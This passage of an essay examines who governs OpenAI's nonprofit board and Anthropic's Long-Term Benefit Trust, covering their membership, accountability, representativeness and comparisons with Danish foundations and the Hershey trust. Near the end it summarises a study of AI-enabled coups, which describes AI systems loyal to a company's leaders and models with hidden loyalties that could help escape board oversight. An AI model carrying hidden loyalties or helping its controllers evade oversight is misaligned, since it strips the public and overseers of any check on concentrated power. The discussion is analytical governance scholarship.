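| OpenAI | Elon Musk | 2015–2018 | US, born in South Africa | Cars and rockets | Founders |
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman | By 2018, to 2023 | US | Software | Founders |
| OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever | By 2018, to 2023 | Israeli-Canadian, US-based | AI research | Founders |
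| OpenAI | Holden Karnofsky | 2017–2021 | US | Philanthropy | Board, alongside a grant from his employer |
| OpenAI | Adam D'Angelo | Since 2018 | US | Internet companies | Board |
| OpenAI | Tasha McCauley | 2018–2023 | US | Technology | Board |
| OpenAI | Reid Hoffman | By 2019, to 2023 | US | Internet companies, investment | Board |
| OpenAI | Shivon Zilis | To 2023 | Canadian | AI investment | Board |
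| OpenAI | Will Hurd | 2021–2023 | US | Politics, security | Board |
| OpenAI | Helen Toner | 2021–2023 | Australian, US-based | AI policy | Board |
| OpenAI | Bret Taylor | Since 2023 | US | Software | Old board, after talks with Altman |
| OpenAI | Larry Summers | 2023–2025 | US | Economics | Old board, after talks with Altman |
| OpenAI | Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Since 2024 | US | Medicine, philanthropy | Board |
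| OpenAI | Nicole Seligman | Since 2024 | US | Law | Board |
| OpenAI | Fidji Simo | 2024–2025 | French-born, US-based | Internet companies | Board |
| OpenAI | Paul Nakasone | Since 2024 | US | National security | Board |
| OpenAI | Zico Kolter | Since 2024 | US | AI safety research | Board |
| OpenAI | Adebayo Ogunlesi | Since 2025 | Nigerian-born, US-based | Investment | Board |
| OpenAI | David Vélez | Since July 2026 | Colombian | Banking | Board |
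| OpenAI | Robin Vince | Since July 2026 | US-based | Banking | Board |
| OpenAI | Paul Christiano | Since September 2026 | US | AI safety research | Board |
| Trust | Neil Buddy Shah | Since 2023 | US | Global health | Anthropic's board |
| Trust | Kanika Bahl | 2023 to January 2026 | US | Development | Anthropic's board |
| Trust | Zach Robinson | 2023 to January 2026 | US | Effective altruism | Anthropic's board |
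| Trust | Jason Matheny | 2023 | US | Policy research, security | Anthropic's board |
| Trust | Paul Christiano | 2023–2024 | US | AI safety research | Anthropic's board |
| Trust | Richard Fontaine | Since June 2025 | US | National security | Trustees |
| Trust | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | US, raised on the Mexican border | Law | Trustees |
| Trust | Ben Bernanke | Since July 2026 | US | Economics | Trustees |
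| Trust | Christopher Stubbs | Since October 2026 | US | Astrophysics | Trustees |

### How the membership changed

Shah is the only founding trustee left. In 2023 most of his colleagues came from AI safety, development or effective altruism. Since then the trustees have added specialists in national security, law and economics, and most recently a physicist. When Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment, it pointed to the growing overlap between AI capabilities and geopolitical risks. When Cuéllar joined, Shah said the Trust needed people who understood how AI was changing the balance of power between nations (Anthropic, 2026).

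Stubbs restores some scientific expertise to the trust. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) reports that Stubbs has written about how to reproduce AI-assisted research when models answer the same question differently. Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence. He should be able to judge whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions, though he hasn't made a career in AI safety. One of the trust's five seats remained vacant after his appointment.

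The new trustees' expertise suits the problems Anthropic faced in 2026, which included a temporary government ban on selling its two best models to foreigners. But a trustee who is useful to the company in Washington may not be good at overseeing it. In August Anthropic hired Cuéllar as its first chief global affairs officer, to manage its relations with governments. He reports to Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. In January he was planning to return to Stanford that summer, so he probably did not join the Trust with this job in mind.

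Still, the other trustees now know that the company may hire them. The ban on owning Anthropic stock protects their independence less if they can leave for a senior job at the company. OpenAI has the same problem. Fidji Simo joined the nonprofit's board in March 2024, and a year later OpenAI chose her to run its applications business. Both companies could require trustees and board members to wait a year or two before taking such a job.

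OpenAI's board changed in a similar way after November 2023. When Toner joined, OpenAI (2021) quoted Brockman praising her thinking about the long-term risks of AI. When OpenAI announced three new directors in March 2024, it emphasised their experience of running global organisations and dealing with regulators, and Taylor said they would help the board "oversee OpenAI's growth" as well as pursue the mission. Kolter, who joined that August, brought technical knowledge of safety. Altman was then a member of the Safety and Security Committee, which he left a month later.

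The two companies also draw on some of the same people. Christiano has served on both custodian bodies, and Karnofsky was an OpenAI director until 2021 and later rewrote Anthropic's safety policy. Few people understand the dangers of advanced AI well, so some overlap is hard to avoid. But if this small group shares a mistaken belief, neither custodian body is likely to correct it.

In replies to the LessWrong copy of Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, people in his own field disagreed about such moves. One researcher argued that AI companies had captured much of the AI safety community, and that Christiano was in effect committing himself not to speak honestly about OpenAI. Another thought it reasonable for some people to join powerful institutions and give up their public voice while others stay independent.

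Commenters also asked about the agreement Christiano signed when he left OpenAI in 2021, which restricted criticism of the company. He confirmed that he had signed the standard terms and had never discussed them publicly, and said he owned no OpenAI equity. His years of silence are a reason to doubt that he would speak out now, but he gave a detailed explanation once someone asked. His statement was also blunt about the danger, putting the risk of catastrophe at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three years.

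### Four ways to represent people

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin showed that people use "represent" for several different relationships. Voters authorise a member of parliament to act for them and can hold the member accountable at the next election. A jury may represent a town by resembling it. A court-appointed lawyer represents a small child by acting in the child's interest, even though the child did not choose the lawyer and cannot dismiss her.

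OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their custodian bodies act in humanity's interest, a claim that does not depend on an election. If the bodies represent the public only in this way, the public has to rely heavily on the members' judgment.

Nobody outside the two companies authorised either body, beyond the legal authorisation Delaware gives any corporation or trust. D'Angelo is the only director of the OpenAI Foundation who has served continuously since before the settlement of November 2023. The old board chose Taylor as part of that settlement, and the new board and its successors elected all the others. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees have chosen the rest. Only three trustees were serving when they chose Stubbs.

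The executives also have some influence, because the trustees consult them about new members. Fontaine mentioned conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei in his statement on joining. Dario Amodei welcomed the appointment by repeating his view that democracies must lead in AI development. That view is contested, and the Trust might have benefited from a new trustee who disagreed with it.

Morley and colleagues compare the Trust to a hospital board that appoints its own successors. Self-selection is common among charities and protects them from outside pressure. But a hospital board governs one institution, and patients who dislike it can sometimes go elsewhere, whereas people cannot opt out of a world that transformative AI has changed.

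The Federal Reserve, which Bernanke once chaired, is a better comparison. There he belonged to a small group of experts whose decisions affected millions of people who had never voted for him. But the president had nominated him, the Senate had confirmed him, and Congress could change the law he worked under. As a trustee, he has similar independence but none of these links to voters.

OpenAI's directors are somewhat more accountable than Anthropic's trustees because two attorneys general can take them to court. Anthropic's trustees answer to one another when their one-year terms end, and the company and its larger stockholders can enforce the trust agreement. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that a majority of its directors would be accountable to the Trust as well as to stockholders, but the trustees have no such accountability to the public.

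Neither body is representative of the world's population. In late October, all four trustees were men based in the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's people. OpenAI's board is a little more varied. If nobody has left since September, two of its eleven directors are women, and Vélez has built his career mainly in Latin America. Three directors come from banking or investment.

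No group of five or eleven people could resemble eight billion, and Pitkin warned that resemblance does not guarantee good decisions. Shah, who runs a charity that works mostly in poorer countries, may understand what people there need better than a randomly chosen person would. Still, a body with no members from most of the world is more likely to overlook harms there, such as the loss of call-centre jobs in the Philippines. It also has less right to claim that people there accept its decisions.

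Custodians can still claim to act in humanity's interest. Pitkin thought a representative could go against people's wishes, but not persistently, and only with a good explanation of why those wishes conflicted with the people's interest. On her account, representatives who do not explain their decisions fall short even if the decisions are good.

In October 2025 Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called OpenAI's nonprofit control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Kolter later testified that his committee had delayed models, which is the kind of evidence Weissman wanted. But the committee did not publish its reasons, so outsiders cannot judge whether it delayed the right models for long enough. Anthropic's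 trustees have said even less about their work, but they have a better claim to be impartial because their Trust does not own tens of billions of dollars in the company's stock.

### Voters in two states, and a commission

Voters in California and Delaware elect their attorneys general every four years. These elections are the only way ordinary citizens can remove someone with legal power over either custodian body. This applies much more clearly to the OpenAI Foundation than to the Trust, which is not a charity and has no comparable agreement with either state. The two states have about 40 million people, roughly half a percent of the world's population, and few of their voters are likely to choose an attorney general because of OpenAI.

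California can also regulate Anthropic directly. A state law requires large AI developers to report on their safety standards and on incidents, with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. Anthropic supported the law, which drew on a 2025 study that Cuéllar co-led before he became a trustee. The reports may be useful to the public, but Anthropic earned $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine is too small to change a decision about a valuable model.

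In April 2025, while it still planned to end nonprofit control, OpenAI set up a commission to advise on the nonprofit's future work. Daniel Zingale, who had advised three California governors, convened it. The advisers were the labour leader Dolores Huerta, the foundation executive Monica Lozano, the physician Robert Ross, who had led a large health foundation, and the former Republican fundraiser Jack Oliver. OpenAI noted that Ross had advised two US presidents and that Oliver had co-chaired the musician Bono's anti-poverty campaign. OpenAI said the commission heard from more than 500 nonprofits and community leaders.

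In July the commission recommended that a nonprofit continue to control OpenAI, because the technology was too consequential for a corporation to govern alone. It also wanted the nonprofit to start spending immediately, especially on economic opportunity and helping people understand AI. According to the Associated Press, the commission called for an organisation accessible to everyday people and governed by them.

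OpenAI accepted the report's recommendations that required it to give up little control. The nonprofit set up a $50 million fund the day after the report appeared, and by the end of the year it had given most of that money to community groups. The nonprofit also stayed in control of the business, though OpenAI had already decided that in May. OpenAI did not give ordinary people a role in governing the nonprofit. The next directors it appointed were two bank executives and an AI researcher.

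The commission was therefore consultative, and OpenAI could ignore its advice. It heard mostly from American groups, many of which could hope for grants. That gave them more reason to advise the nonprofit on how to spend its money than to antagonise the company over when to release a model.

In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the answers. Anthropic is not known to have asked the public who should serve on the Trust, though the same method could easily produce a list of candidates, or at least of qualifications.

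### Foundations that already control large companies

Danish foundations control several large companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. A founder typically gives a foundation enough voting stock to keep control permanently, while other investors can buy the remaining shares. The foundation has no owners, but a government agency supervises it. It also has to follow its charter, which usually requires it to look after the company and give some of the profits to good causes.

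Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. Supporters of foundation ownership often cite this research's finding that such a company has about a 60 percent chance of lasting 40 years, compared with about 10 percent for others.

The difference may be partly due to selection. Founders usually create a foundation for a company that is already successful, so these companies might have lasted longer under any owner. Longevity is also a poor measure of what OpenAI and Anthropic promise. A foundation that owns a brewery can keep it in business for a century without having to decide whether its product is too dangerous to sell. OpenAI's directors might one day have to sacrifice the company for the mission, and a structure good at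 keeping companies in business could make that harder.

The Danish model shows that a foundation can replace a company's board without being forced to reverse the decision. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground in the market for weight-loss drugs, its chair and six other directors agreed to step down over a disagreement with the controlling foundation about the board's future. The foundation's own chair took over. Unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, he was a former chief executive of the company and had a successor board ready. But the dispute was about how to run the business better, so shareholders and staff had less to lose if the foundation succeeded.

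The AI companies could also copy how Carlsberg's foundation selects its board. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters, which is independent of the brewery, elects the board from among the academy's members. Anthropic's executives would find it harder to influence a university, a court or an international scientific body than three sitting trustees, although selection by such a body would not give the trustees a democratic mandate.

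In one American case, an attorney general intervened in a foundation's business decisions. Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, left control of his company to a trust for a school for poor children. By 2002 the trust held about 77 percent of the company's votes and had most of its wealth in the company's stock. The trustees, who chose their own successors, decided to sell the company to diversify. Wrigley, the chewing-gum maker, offered about $12.5 billion.

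Workers and residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared that a buyer would close the local factories. Mike Fisher, the state's attorney general, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale, and a judge temporarily blocked it. In September the trustees voted 10 to 7 to reject the offer, and most of those who had supported a sale soon left the board.

In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff used Hershey's share price to estimate that the failure of the sale cost stockholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust. Pennsylvania's attorney general had a legal duty to protect the trust's charitable purpose of educating children, but he mostly protected people who worked and voted in the state. Even if the town deserved protection, the case shows a problem for OpenAI. If humanity's interest required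 a long halt to a profitable model, California's attorney general would have to weigh that interest against jobs and tax revenue in his own state.

### Whether a private board may decide for humanity

Defenders of these bodies can argue that a dangerous model could harm people who can't vote in American elections, including foreigners, children and people not yet born. Stockholders have votes in the company, but they mostly represent their own financial interests. A small group without a financial stake could at least consider everyone's interests, and its members could learn enough about the technology to ask good questions. Courts and central banks rest on a similar idea.

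The argument makes a stronger case for preferring these bodies to the ordinary boards that would otherwise be in charge than for the way they choose their members. Future generations cannot complain if trustees misjudge their interests, so trustees who claim to act for them need closer supervision. Nobody reviews the trustees' judgments about people who will be born in 2100, whereas a judge can review what a child's lawyer does.

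Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who advised OpenAI on policy and talked to Anthropic while it designed the Trust, was glad that both companies were thinking structurally about AI's risks and how to distribute its benefits. She also thought a crisis like OpenAI's could happen at Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such a task was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

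Critics object to making that gamble at all. In May 2026, Whitehead's *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* argued that individual judgment should not be the last safeguard. She pointed out that most banks that failed in the global financial crisis had met the criteria for good governance on paper. She wrongly counted Amazon and Google among those with ultimate authority over Anthropic, although neither can vote. Her main argument does not depend on this error, and Anthropic's listing six months later strengthened her case by giving seven founders a majority of the general vote.

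Dario Amodei has made similar criticisms. When *60 Minutes* asked him in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he answered that no one had, and said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay on the dangers of powerful AI, he ranked AI companies just below authoritarian and democratic states among those who might use it to seize power. The companies have the data centres, the best models and daily contact with millions of users, whom they could try to manipulate. He called for close scrutiny of how AI companies are governed.

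In its filing nine months later, Anthropic described its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard. The two positions are compatible if one believes the founders are unusually trustworthy. But leaders of any company could believe that about themselves, and Amodei's essay gives outsiders good reason to want a check that does not rely on that belief.

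In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a company could escape its board's control entirely. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials or employees, who can refuse, but AI systems that do their work might not. The study identifies three dangers: AI systems loyal to an institution's leaders, hidden loyalties built into a model, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

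OpenAI's employees had enough leverage in 2023 to reverse the board's decision to dismiss the chief executive. If AI did most of the employees' work, a board could dismiss a chief executive with less worry about mass resignations. But the board would also depend on whoever controlled the AI systems to carry out the dismissal, and that would probably be the same executive. Employees who supported the board would have lost their leverage too.

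The custodians might also have very little time to act. Christiano thinks that within six months of fully automating AI research, a company could make more progress in algorithms than the field has made in nearly a decade. A board that meets every few months could miss most of that. Before the research was fully automated, the custodians would need people inside the company who could check how it trained its models and who was using them.

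These scenarios are speculative, and a company would still depend on chip suppliers, electricity and governments for some time. But the founders of both companies designed their custodian bodies for extreme situations, and in these scenarios, halting a release or replacing directors might come too late.

Critics who reject private control would give elected governments the final decision. That has its own dangers. Amodei ranked states above companies on his list, and the US government spent part of 2026 pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Zingale, who convened OpenAI's commission, thought AI was too important to entrust to any one sector, including government. Christiano, the only person to have served on both custodian bodies, wrote when he joined the second that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination.
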